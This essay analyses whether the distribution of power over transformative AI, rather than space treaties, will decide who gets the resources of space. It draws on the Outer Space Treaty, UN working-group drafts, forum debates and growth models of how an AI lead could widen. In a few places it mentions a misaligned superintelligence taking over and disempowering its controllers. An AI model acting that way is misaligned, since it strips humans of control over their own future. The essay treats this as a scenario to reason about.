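# Whether control of transformative AI will decide who gets the resources of space

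## The question and the terms it turns on

Space governance means the treaties, national laws, licences and norms on who may do what, and own what, beyond Earth. Its central text is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Some people who think about the long-term future doubt that space governance will much affect who gets space resources, meaning the energy and matter beyond Earth, from asteroids and sunlight to other star systems. They expect transformative AI (AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did) to arrive before anyone can exploit those resources on a large scale. They then expect whoever controls the AI to take the resources or share them out, regardless of the law. Their view, the downstream claim, is that the distribution of power over advanced AI, not space law, will determine who gets space resources. Opponents hold the independent-lever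 view, which is that space rules can change who gets the resources even if the distribution of AI power stays the same.

Suppose that a company has by far the best AI in the world and the backing of its government. It sends robots to a metal-rich asteroid, where they dig, smelt, and build solar collectors and more robots, with little direction from people on Earth. The collectors power computers in orbit, where SpaceX and other firms are already considering data centres (LaRivee and Petit, 2026, *In space, everyone can hear you stream*). After some years the company controls more energy than the rest of humanity. Other governments object that the company's own government long ago ratified a treaty that bars any state from appropriating a celestial body. The company replies that it has claimed no territory and is only mining. What does the treaty change?

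### How much energy is at stake

Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions, so at Earth's distance from the Sun, d, it covers a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². The fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

With R at about 6,370 km and d at about 150 million km, this comes to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Measurements of solar power give the same fraction. According to the NASA Earth Observatory, sunlight arrives at the top of the atmosphere at about 1,360 watts per square metre, which makes 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts over Earth's disc. NASA's *Basic Facts about the Sun* puts the Sun's whole output at 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, and dividing the first total by the second gives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology also publishes this fraction, as 0.000000045%, in *The Solar Constant*.

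Sources word the number differently. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* puts it at less than a billionth, which is correct but imprecise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives "around two-billionths", which is more than four times too large if taken literally. MacAskill and Moorhouse probably meant one two-billionth, which is about right, and the error doesn't affect their argument.

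They also estimate that humanity's energy production equals roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Combined with the fraction above, this means the Sun gives off about 22 trillion times as much energy as people now produce. An actor that captured one millionth of the Sun's output would have about 2,200 times all the sunlight that falls on Earth. The extreme case is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun and capturing much of its output. These figures are physical upper limits, not forecasts of what anyone will build.

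MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a modest lead could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the whole world if it chooses. They expect an industrial explosion, very fast growth of physical production once AI and robots can build more robots and factories. A country or company that reached off-world resources first could turn a temporary technological lead into a lasting material one. They compare this to Russia, which enlarged its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and still draws power from that land. In space, they argue, the leader might come to dominate everyone else without fighting anyone, or even making anyone poorer in absolute terms. They think the first division of other star systems could also be subject to lock-in, meaning that it would be very hard to reverse, because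 a settled system looks easier to defend than to attack.

### What the treaty covers

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty (United Nations, 2002) bars nations from appropriating any part of outer space by claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Lawyers call this the principle of non-appropriation.

Under Article VI, states bear international responsibility for national activities in space, including those of "non-governmental entities" such as companies. The appropriate state must authorise a company's activities and supervise them continuously. The treaty therefore applies to the company in the example through its government, which answers for what the company does. This arrangement assumes that the government is able and willing to supervise the company.

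Several other articles help the company. Article I makes outer space free for all states to explore and use, but requires them to do so for the benefit of all countries. Under Article VIII, ownership of a launched object does not change in space, so the robots and any collectors sent up from Earth remain the operator's property. The article also covers objects constructed on a celestial body, but it is less clear how far it covers a free-floating collector made wholly from asteroid metal. Article IX requires states to have due regard to one another's interests and to consult before any activity that might cause harmful interference. The treaty sets up no court and no penalty for breaking Article II, and Article XVI lets a state withdraw on one year's written notice.

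The treaty does not specify whether a miner owns the ore. On a permissive reading, Article II forbids owning the place being mined, but the freedom to use space includes keeping what one digs up. On a strict reading, removing an asteroid piece by piece is appropriation "by means of use", even if it is called extraction. The United States, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed laws that adopt the permissive reading, as 80,000 Hours notes, and the American-led Artemis Accords lean toward it.

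A working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space has been trying to narrow the gap by drafting recommended principles for consensus agreement, under a plan that ends in 2027 (UNOOSA, the UN office for space affairs, *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*). *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), a draft by the group's chair and vice-chair, separates provisions on which members broadly shared an understanding from those on which they did not. The provisions without a shared understanding included the statement that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", which would have settled the matter. The statement was still among them in the next version, on which Space Renaissance International, an observer organisation, commented in October 2025 (*Input to the Working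 Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, 2025).

In April 2026 the chair told delegates at the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, that the group would hold up to six more meetings, aiming for consensus by 2027. A consolidated draft of the principles followed in September. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) describes how the chair had selected, combined or removed earlier alternatives in that draft. States can still revise it, and the principles will not be legally binding even if every state agrees to them.

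The proposed definition of "space resources" in the July 2025 draft matters more for the example than the dispute about ore, because it may exclude solar energy. The phrase that would exclude it is in square brackets, which mark unsettled wording. If the phrase stays, the principles would cover the metal for the collectors but not the sunlight, which is worth far more.

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a reason why such details could matter. They write that other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could if an exclusive grab clearly violated international law. But under current law the company has a respectable legal defence, so any violation would not be clear, and governments that would rather avoid a confrontation would have an excuse not to intervene. That weakens the case that today's treaty would restrain anyone in the company's position. The two camps disagree about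 whether a clearer rule would do better.

### Three strengths of the downstream claim

People who say that AI will decide the matter may mean quite different things.

- In the strong form, rules change nothing. However AI power ends up distributed, space resources go where they would have gone without any treaty.
- In the conditional form, rules matter only if power stays divided after advanced AI. A single dominant actor ignores them, while rivals who can hurt one another may find them useful.
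- In the modest form, rules matter, but less than AI does.

The strong form is the easiest to refute, because one convincing case of a rule that changes how space resources are divided would be enough. The natural argument for it is washout, which happens when later events override an early effort's influence. 80,000 Hours lists washout among the main objections to working on space governance and thinks transformative AI could make it especially likely, but does not rule out lasting influence.

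Under the conditional form of the claim, the value of space rules depends almost entirely on how likely power is to stay divided. Two people may agree entirely about what rules can do among rivals, yet the one who gives divided power a 5% chance will consider space rules nearly worthless, and the one who gives it an 80% chance will not. The conditional form would be false if a dominant actor had its own reasons to follow a rule.

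The modest form is compatible with the independent-lever view. Carson Ezell, who works on space governance, grants that specific regulations from before human-level AI will quite probably not be very important, but still expects parts of the framework to outlast its arrival. Space rules could also matter less than AI and still matter a great deal. A rule that moved 1% of the Sun's output from one owner to another would reallocate about 22 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. The modest form can justify working on AI first, and 80,000 Hours uses a similar idea this way, but it doesn't justify concluding that space rules make no difference. That conclusion requires the strong form, or the conditional form together with a confident forecast that power will end up in one place.

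### Who might hold the power

"Whoever controls AI" covers at least four cases, and a treaty would meet different obstacles in each.

The holder might be an AI system itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat AI takeover as a serious possibility, in which systems with goals at odds with human interests disempower the people who try to control them. Such a system would presumably be a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No government would be left to enforce the treaty against it, so human law could affect its conduct only if its own goals gave it a reason to respect that law.

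Or a small group might hold it, such as the heads of a company or a ruler and a few aides. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who can desert them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an automated army and bureaucracy would remove that dependence. Supervision under Article VI might then fail, because the state might answer to the people it should supervise.

One state or bloc differs from the small group, even if it is just as far ahead of the rest of the world, because it may have courts, a legislature, allies and voters, some of whom care whether it keeps its word. It could lawfully leave the treaty after a year's notice, but it would have to do so in public and with the support of its own institutions. Calling both cases "a dominant actor" hides most of what might keep a rule in force.

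If several rivals remain, none can simply take everything, so they have to fight, bargain or tolerate one another. A rival's disagreement point is what it would get without a deal. A rule could matter by shifting these points or by marking a line that all the rivals recognise. This is the case in which even the conditional form allows rules to have an effect.

### What would count as an independent effect

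Write A for the distribution of AI power when large-scale expansion into space begins, R for the space rules at that moment, and O for the allocation that results: who controls which resources, and on what terms. Rules have an independent effect if, for some fixed A, two different sets of rules lead to different allocations:

O(A, R₁) ≠ O(A, R₂)

Chance also affects the allocation, so strictly the comparison is between the probabilities of different allocations. In the strong form, the two sides are equal for every A. In the conditional form, they are equal whenever A puts all the power in one place. In the modest form, they differ, but changing A shifts the allocation more than changing R does.

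A powerful actor's compliance with a rule is weak evidence that the rule changed the outcome, since the actor may not have wanted to do anything the rule forbade. Powerful actors can also write the rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that early leaders could use their temporary influence to shape national and international regulation. Outcomes would then match the rules without being caused by them. Rules can also affect who holds AI power, for example if rules about orbital data centres helped to decide who wins the AI race. That would be a real effect of space law, but it would work through A, so it wouldn't show what rules do once A is given. The date at which A is measured matters too. Energy from space can run more computers, so the allocation of space resources soon affects AI power, and anyone who measured A ten years into the expansion would be holding fixed part of the result they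 were trying to explain.

No actor with superintelligence has yet had to decide whether to honour a rule about asteroids, so every kind of evidence on the question requires extrapolation. Philosophical argument can show which assumptions the downstream claim needs, but not whether they hold. Growth models bear on A by estimating how far an AI lead might widen, given assumptions about returns to research and production. Engineering estimates bear on whether space would open a second contest after the one on Earth or merely give more to its winner. Bargaining theory describes how a rule could restrain a stronger party, but not how strong the restraint would be. The record of powerful states under resource rules is the only evidence of how rules work on real, unequal parties, though none of those parties had a lead close to the one in question. Today's AI and rocket companies offer some evidence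 of who the holders might be and how they treat regulators who can still stop them. Expert estimates turn all of this into probabilities without adding any observation of the event.

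## The argument that early space rules will not survive advanced AI

People have mostly argued for the downstream claim in reply to calls for more work on space governance. Tobias Baumann's *Space governance is important, tractable and neglected* (2020) called such work time-sensitive and recommended it to longtermists, who give great weight to their effects on the distant future. Fin Moorhouse made a longer case in a February 2022 problem profile for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, and posted a version on the Effective Altruism Forum that May. Transformative AI came last among the objections in that version. One reader complained that this was far too late, since AI might determine whether anything else in the profile mattered.

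The argument below combines that reader's comments, those of a later critic and the objections that 80,000 Hours lists against its own case.

1. Large-scale expansion into space needs transformative AI, so the AI will come first.
2. Transformative AI may overturn the political order that produced the earlier rules.
3. Whoever controls the most advanced AI will be able to ignore those rules or rewrite them.
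4. If that AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what people want it to pursue, it will quickly surpass all earlier research on how to govern space.

The conclusion is that work on space rules today will have little or no effect on who gets space resources.

That conclusion is about work done today, whereas the strong form of the downstream claim is about whatever rules are in force when expansion begins. If governments scrapped every space agreement in 2035, wrote a new one with an AI's help, and then divided the asteroids as it prescribed, the early work would have had no lasting effect, but a rule would still have decided who got the asteroids. Early work can fail in two ways: its rules may not survive until someone needs them, or they may survive but nobody obeys them. Political upheaval and better research by AI could each cause the first failure. Only the claim that the AI's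 controller can ignore rules concerns the second, and the strong form depends on that claim.

### Which comes first

80,000 Hours grants, as an objection to its own case, that one might reasonably expect transformative AI to arrive before widespread space settlement, because such projects look very hard without widespread automation of engineering. Moorhouse came close to the critical reader's view, agreeing that transformative AI features in basically every future where space matters greatly this century. In the reader's hypothetical example, a self-sustaining settlement on Mars would take 80 years without advanced AI, but the AI arrives after 60. An aligned AI might then make those 60 years of progress obsolete within about five years.

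The premise that advanced AI will arrive before large-scale space settlement is a forecast about timing, so reasoning about power or law can't establish it. It also depends on what counts as large-scale, as Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, pointed out in a comment under *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane* (2025), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. Stone argued that some states and companies may gain lasting control of launch capacity, fuel depots, asteroids or the Moon's poles before advanced AI exists. These holdings would be tiny compared with a Dyson swarm, but they could determine who is able to start building one. AI may well arrive before space is settled but too late to affect the moves that shape its settlement. Stone thinks early work on space matters even more if AI's sudden acceleration comes closer to 2060 than 2030, because the space industry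 would have longer to grow first.

If AI comes soon, that isn't all bad news for early rules either. As 80,000 Hours notes, washout looks more likely the further away serious settlement is, so an AI that brings settlement closer gives today's rules fewer years to get through. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that in any ordinary year there is a 1% chance that something overrides a given rule. Over 100 years without advanced AI, the rule survives with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If AI brings the expansion forward to 15 years from now, the rule has an 86% chance of surviving ordinary events, but it must also survive the arrival of AI. Call the chance that AI's arrival overrides it q. The early arrival of AI then improves the rule's prospects if

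0.86 × (1 − q) > 0.37

which holds whenever q is below about 57%. People who accept the downstream claim would presumably put q much higher than that. They need an argument for the high figure, though, and the order in which AI and settlement arrive doesn't provide one.

### What an upheaval would leave standing

80,000 Hours suggests that the political order will perhaps have changed after very powerful AI arrives. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that early space rules would not survive, because legal commitments sometimes outlive the governments that made them. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, for example, Russia took over its place in the Outer Space Treaty. The argument also needs the separate claim that the new order would have no use for the old rules.

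80,000 Hours cites the United States Constitution as a precedent for durability, since it has stayed in force while the country's population grew from about 4 million to well over 300 million. In a note to the forum version, Moorhouse undercut the example by observing that most constitutions don't last nearly as long, so people should start out very sceptical that a space constitution written today would survive long enough to matter. The note is more persuasive than the example, because the US Constitution is unusually long-lived. The American growth also took more than two centuries, and an industrial explosion could bring a comparable change in far less time.

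However, an early rule may not need to last for centuries. 80,000 Hours describes a fast scenario in which people launch many self-replicating probes at once, and the probes settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle. The values and forms of government they carry might then stay fixed for an extraordinarily long time. In that case, a rule about what the probes may do would have to survive only until the launch, because lock-in would preserve its effects.

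Carson Ezell had another reason to expect some early space governance to survive. In the comments on *Announcing the Space Futures Initiative* (Ezell, Chang and Willner, 2022), the launch notice of a research group, a reader doubted that space governance could become truly important before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Ezell placed less hope in specific regulations than in mechanisms for coordination that could grow along with activity in space. For example, new machines could suddenly make a rule fixing the width of the safety zone around a lunar mine pointless, while a standing procedure for settling disputes between miners doesn't depend on which machines they use.

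This is the best reason in the exchanges for thinking that some mechanisms would survive an upheaval. But Ezell stated it as an expectation and gave no example of a mechanism that had survived a comparable change. A mechanism could also outlast the arrival of AI but be too slow to influence anything. The UN working group on space resources, for example, has spent years seeking consensus on non-binding principles. Ezell also suggested testing forms of governance in space before applying them to AI. That might be valuable, but it would work by changing how people govern AI, so it doesn't support the independent-lever view.

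80,000 Hours also reports a worry that rules made now might lock in a worse framework than people could devise later, so perhaps it would be better to wait. This objection assumes that early rules last, so anyone who makes it can't also fully accept the washout objection. If today's rules have a 5% chance of lasting, their benefits and their mistakes both have only a 5% chance of lasting. The worry also applies much less to exploratory research than to passing laws.

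### Whether the AI's controller could ignore the rules

The reader who criticised Moorhouse's profile thought that a superintelligence acting on its own goals would probably become a singleton, a single decision-maker that no rival could resist. It was unclear to the reader how present work on space could matter if that happened. But political upheaval doesn't necessarily produce a singleton, because several powers can replace an old order. AI arriving before space settlement doesn't imply a singleton either. The claim that one will emerge needs separate evidence, such as models of whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world.

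The reader listed five possible futures. Work on space is wasted in two of them, where a misaligned AI ruins humanity's prospects or an aligned singleton outdoes everything people had worked out before. Early work might be worth something in the other three, where superintelligence takes far longer than people expect, humanity holds off from building it for centuries, or several national AIs fail to cooperate, in which case existing norms could help a little. The reader thought that futures without a singleton were unlikely. This argument combines the conditional form of the downstream claim with a forecast that power will end up in one place, and it depends mostly on the forecast.

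Stone argued similarly against a different critic that AI might serve one party rather than the whole world, that several AIs might have owners with competing goals, or that companies might control systems of uneven ability. Stone accepted that early space governance is plausibly unimportant if AI goes either catastrophically or perfectly. Stone asked what share of futures end at one of those extremes, but nobody in the discussion gave a figure.

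Even if a singleton does emerge, its power to ignore a rule doesn't show that it would. If "controls the most advanced AI" just means "can do whatever it likes", the premise is true by definition but doesn't establish what the controller would want to do. An aligned AI might treat existing agreements as evidence of what people want. The word "rewrite" also suggests that the controller would care about acceptance by other governments or its own officials, since an actor that could freely ignore a rule would otherwise have no reason to rewrite it.

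### The case for waiting

Unlike the others, the premise about obsolete research assumes that AI goes well. It also assumes that someone will want good rules and follow them, since otherwise better research would be no more useful than the old. So it supports leaving the work until later, but not the strong form of the downstream claim.

In December 2025, also in a comment under the post by Bentham's Bulldog, Yarrow Bouchard argued for waiting. Bouchard doubts the arguments that AGI is near, but supposed that it arrives in ten years and then brings a century of progress every decade. Work on space governance that would take ten years before AGI would then take only one year afterwards, so Bouchard suggested that the subject could wait until year eleven.

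A year's delay costs very little in itself. 80,000 Hours quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that galaxies last for billions of years, so the risk that expansion goes wrong matters far more than a delay of years or decades. The danger is that somebody else doesn't wait. Whatever speeds up research on governance will probably speed up rockets, robots and mines too. Let governance go g times faster than today and space industry s times faster. Governance work that would take W years at today's pace then takes W/g years. In that time, space industry makes as much progress as it would make at today's pace in

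s × W/g years

With Bouchard's numbers, W, g and s are all 10. The rules are ready after one calendar year, but by then the space industry has made ten years' worth of progress. If AI speeds up diplomacy only twofold, because ministers and parliaments still have to agree, the rules take five years and industry makes fifty years' worth of progress. Waiting is safe if governance speeds up much more than industry, or if everyone refrains from expanding in the meantime. An agreement to refrain would itself be a space rule, and it would need to be in place before the acceleration began.

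Uncertainty about who will win the AI race also gives today's negotiators a reason to share that later negotiators may lack. Bentham's Bulldog, summarising the work of MacAskill and Moorhouse, writes that once superintelligence exists it will be obvious who holds power, so it will no longer be in everyone's interest to stop a lone actor from taking control. Two governments that each expect an even chance of winning may both prefer a guaranteed half of the asteroids to a gamble on all or nothing. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to share, and better research won't bring the uncertainty back. Even if the two had agreed to share beforehand, the winner might not honour the bargain.

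Bouchard argued that if AGI couldn't work out space governance, it would be either not capable enough or not aligned, and people should work on that fault instead. Stone replied that even if an AI were capable and under control, important people might ignore its advice, or the law might keep it out of government. Bouchard also counted the locking in of values as an alignment or control problem. The dilemma is hard to escape mainly because Bouchard stretches these terms. If an AI does exactly what one government wants, researchers have no technical fault to fix, but every other government still has a dispute with the government that owns it.

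### Does the argument prove too much?

Another reader of Moorhouse's profile thought the objection from AI would count against every project not directly about AI. Moorhouse developed the point, arguing that anyone confident that no early work on space will prove useful must be sceptical in general about efforts to improve governance, or even values. Moorhouse was not fully sceptical about those efforts, and thought the chance of making a difference was not quite zero if people became confident, before transformative AI arrived, that nobody should set out to settle space immediately afterwards. But Moorhouse conceded that probably not much early work would last, and was significantly less excited about long-term space governance than about AI alignment and AI governance.

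The reply succeeds only if the argument implies that nearly all work on governance and values is not worth doing, and if that conclusion is absurd. The critical reader denied that the argument implies so much. Work on health, animal welfare or today's institutions does good before AI arrives, so it is worth something even if AI then changes everything, whereas rules for settlements that might begin in 80 to 200 years do good only afterwards. The reader agreed with Moorhouse that arms control in space escapes the objection, since a war over satellites could do harm much sooner. Work on AI governance also escapes it, because that work affects how AI arrives. The argument still counts against projects, such as writing constitutions for Mars, that do nothing to shape AI and bring benefits only after it arrives, but that conclusion isn't absurd.

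Moorhouse's reply works better against the claim that early work can have no effect, and the critical reader's next answer helps show why. The reader separated questions that an aligned superintelligence could answer from people's willingness to act well. The AI could solve engineering problems, or work out whether settling space would be good according to a particular moral theory. But making sure that its developers care about other people, and perhaps about animals, might need early preparation. Once the reader accepts this, it is hard to deny that early work on space norms could last in the same way. If most people come to believe that nobody may take the stars for themselves, that moral attitude is also a norm about space, and it could influence whoever ends up in control even if every treaty lapsed.

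So the reply refutes the claim that early work on space is certain to be futile, but not the claim that it will probably achieve little. Argument alone cannot settle how likely a lasting effect is. That depends on how likely AI is to leave one actor in charge, what that actor would want, and how fast governments could reach agreement compared with how fast industry could grow.

Stone had argued that AI might lock in existing control of space resources, the institutions governments use to coordinate, and early military positions. Bouchard replied that this argument, too, proves too much. If AI could lock in space governance, Bouchard said, it could also lock in dictatorship, military power, racism, class differences and the market position of every large company, and many of these matter more, at least in the near term. Bouchard argued that nobody could fix all of them in ten years, so if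 AGI would lock in the world's faults, people should work on AGI.

This argument is persuasive as advice about priorities, because preventing AI from locking anything in would do more good than improving one of the many things it would lock in. But it supports Stone as a claim about causes. If AGI locks in whatever space rules are in force when it arrives, then different rules lead to different allocations, and the strong form of the downstream claim is false. Some things would also be harder to undo than others. A company can lose its market and a dictatorship can fall, but nobody can redirect a self-replicating probe on its way to another star unless its makers built it to respond to messages from Earth. 80,000 Hours suggests agreements that would require probes to be built this way, but these would not affect probes that had already left.

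## Growth models of whether an AI lead decides everything on Earth

Some of the evidence on whether one actor will end up in charge comes from growth models, which start with today's unequal economies and estimate how far the gap could widen once machines do all the work. The most relevant is in Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Davidson calls the piece speculative and its conclusions lightly held. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. If that happened, other countries might have little left to bargain with when space was divided.

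### Why a lead would widen

In recent history, economies have grown at a roughly steady percentage rate, so their relative sizes have changed slowly. If the United States produces eight times as much as the United Kingdom and both grow at 3% a year, the United States still produces eight times as much a century later. Growth doesn't speed up partly because a country can spend its output on more machines but can't manufacture more workers to run them. AGI would remove that limit if it could also do physical work through robots. Output would pay for more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output.

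That loop alone would make growth fast, but at a constant percentage rate. Twice as many robots and factories would make twice as much, including twice as many new robots and factories. The rate would keep rising if the larger workforce also did more research, and that research made each robot and factory more productive. Economists call this superexponential growth.

Davidson illustrates it with a simple formula:

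Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y(t) is a country's output after t years, Y₀ is its output at the start, and k is a constant. The formula follows from assuming that the growth rate at any moment is k times output, so doubling output doubles the growth rate.

Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, k is 0.001, and the countries do not trade or share technology. These numbers are illustrative and are not Davidson's. The leader initially grows at 6% a year and the follower at 4%.

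| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

Both countries are on the same growth path, with the follower 8.3 years behind, which is how long it takes to grow from 40 to 60. The delay stays constant, but growth accelerates, so the leader's economy becomes an ever larger multiple of the follower's. Davidson makes the same point using today's growth rate. At 3% a year, a country whose economy is 50% larger is about 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large.

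The formula gives the leader infinite output when kY₀t reaches 1, after 16.7 years, so real growth must depart from the formula before then. The timing matters because most of the widening happens near the end. The leader gains nine percentage points in the first ten years and another 17 in the next five, by the end of which its economy is growing at 60% a year. If physical limits stopped the acceleration around year ten, the world would have a strong leader and a substantial rival, which is far short of a decisive strategic advantage. Davidson accepts that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to produce the vast majority of it, and thinks that doubling within weeks is plausible at the limits of technology.

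### Trade and foreign supplies

If a country is closed to the rest of the world, its growth depends only on its own output. Once countries trade, the larger trading bloc grows faster, even if the largest single country is outside it. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. In the example, if an AI leader started with 40% of world output and everyone else traded together with the other 60%, the leader's share would fall to 31% after ten years. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies, to outgrow the rest.

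Davidson thinks the United States might come to produce most of the world's output by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of the total. The same calculation gives China two-thirds. Britain's rise is a weak precedent, though, because it took four centuries and ended at only 8% of world output. An alliance looks like an easier route to a majority. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half of world output. But the margin is so thin that the departure of any one of them would probably erase it. Even if the alliance outgrew everyone else, its governments would still share power and have to agree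 on how to divide whatever it gained.

Refusing to trade also reduces the leader's output. If the two countries in the example traded so freely that they grew as a single economy of 100, the leader would produce 120 after five years, compared with 86 on its own. By refusing, it would give up more than a quarter of its output to raise its share from 60% to 63%, in the hope of a much larger share later.

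A leading country that stopped trading would also lose supplies. No country makes advanced computer chips alone, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, already knows. Davidson replies by imagining that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader keeps its share of world output, and if its economy then doubles every year or faster, it soon makes up the loss. Because the leader would do well even without a deal, it might negotiate one that lets it outgrow the others without any break in trade, or it might withdraw from trade gradually.

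The reply depends on everyone losing the same proportion. If the leader's 60 fell to 20 while the others' 40 fell only to 27, the leader would have 43% of what remained, and the others could outgrow the leader. Countries that control a scarce supply would have strong reason to aim for that result.

### Whether others could copy the leader

One objection that Davidson finds fairly convincing is that the leader has to invent new technology, whereas others can buy, copy or steal it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods.

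Stopping this would require more than better security. AI is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and workers, most of which are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell their AI's services to German manufacturers, for example, and the AI would show German workers how to build robots in existing German factories. To keep Germany from gaining those robots, the US government would have to forbid sales that made American companies richer. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block the spread of technology. This would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also make the effort.

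Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, thinks technology would spread to rivals too slowly to erase an AI leader's advantage. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued that even a gradual AI transition could let one project pull far ahead. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* corrects a serious mistake in that argument and explains that nobody gained such a lead in the industrial revolution because spies had decades to steal ideas from an entire economy. In an AI transition, one company could hoard its ideas, and its rivals might have only months to steal them.

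In the comments on Davidson's piece on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo extended this to countries. Human engineers would still need about as long to reverse-engineer a product as they do now. If the leader progresses at 100 times the normal speed, a six-month delay in copying the leader's products puts a follower behind by what would normally be 50 years of progress. Leaks would also become rarer, because AI systems would hold the key knowledge and few people, if any, could pass it on.

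Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying as much as invention. Kokotajlo agreed that it mostly would if both sides had similar AI, but didn't expect the followers to have similar AI in time. Davidson also thought that improvements in AI software would eventually slow, which would let others catch up while industry still had years of growth ahead. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial booms to overlap, so that a lead of six months could be enough.

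Kokotajlo's reply is strong if unaided people are trying to copy what a superintelligence has designed. It is weaker against Davidson's German example, where the leader's own companies bring in the technology. Kokotajlo expected the leader to keep its best systems and sell inferior ones, but that is the kind of deliberate policy Davidson said a lead needs.

### The fear of setting a precedent

If 100 people each controlled 1% of output, 51 of them could trade only with one another until the other 49 had a negligible share. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. People who saw this coming might prefer an arrangement in which no group ever outgrows the rest.

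Davidson suggests several reasons this fear might not stop anyone. The members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. A shared ideology, such as democracy, might hold them together. They might use AI to make a binding commitment never to split. Or the leader might be a single country, whose government could stop half of its economy from breaking away. Davidson finds ideology and government power the most convincing.

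Government power is a good answer for a country that has more than half of world output by itself, but it doesn't help an alliance. If AI can bind allies to a commitment never to turn on one another, it may also be able to bind rivals to an agreement on sharing space, which would make a space treaty more credible. Davidson doesn't draw this consequence.

### Could a company do it?

Davidson thinks it plausible but unlikely that a single company could outgrow the world. A company has one advantage over a country, since it can refuse any sale that would help its rivals. But it would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. That would give it nearly all of the world's intellectual labour, but it would still need machines, buildings and factories.

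The world has about $400 trillion of such physical capital. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before another company catches up in AI. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with $512 trillion after nine doublings, which is more than everyone else has. Davidson estimated that the doubling time just after AGI would be about one year. At that rate, the company would need nearly nine years to overtake everyone else, even if nobody else built anything in the meantime.

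Davidson later decided to start counting from when AI software has finished its burst of rapid improvement, since the company would then have far more capable AI. That makes fast doubling more plausible, though Davidson said in the comments that it was still a bad bet. The company would also have to keep its own government from intervening throughout, using the courts and lobbying, and the government would have strong national security reasons to intervene.

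### How a lead on Earth would carry over into space

Davidson also argues that a country could pull ahead by seizing resources that nobody owns yet, above all the sunlight that misses Earth. The effect depends on how the parties would divide those resources.

If each country takes a share in proportion to its output, the division doesn't enlarge anyone's lead, but it can make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose that technology in the example reaches its limits when either country's output is 500. The leader gets there after 14.7 years, when it has 84% of their combined output. The follower gets there after 23 years, and from then on they are equal. But if the two divide the solar system's energy at year 14.7, the leader takes 84% of it, and the follower can no longer catch up by copying.

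This complicates the downstream claim, because in this version of the model an AI lead has no permanent effect until the leader uses it to gain ownership of something scarce. A rule that delayed that step until the follower caught up would greatly change the allocation. But someone would have to enforce the rule for more than eight years against a country that started with five times the follower's output, and the model doesn't explain how.

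Davidson also asks whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system's resources, but leaves the answer open. Other countries might resist because they could foresee that this would leave them at the leader's mercy. But the leader might gain large advantages by moving first, or might convincingly promise to respect everyone's sovereignty on Earth. The growth model doesn't cover the engineering questions of how fast anyone could build collectors and whether a leader could keep rivals from launching.

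Space rules would serve different purposes in the two cases. In year ten, for example, the leader has 69% of output and the follower 31%.

- If the parties would divide space in proportion to output anyway, a rule that tells them to do so changes nothing. A rule of equal shares would move 19% of the Sun's output to the follower, but the leader would have to accept less than its strength could get it.
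- If the winner would take everything, a rule of proportional shares would move 31% of the Sun's output to the follower. That is about 680 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. The rule would do more than any rule could in the proportional case if the leader obeyed it, and the leader would lose more by obeying.

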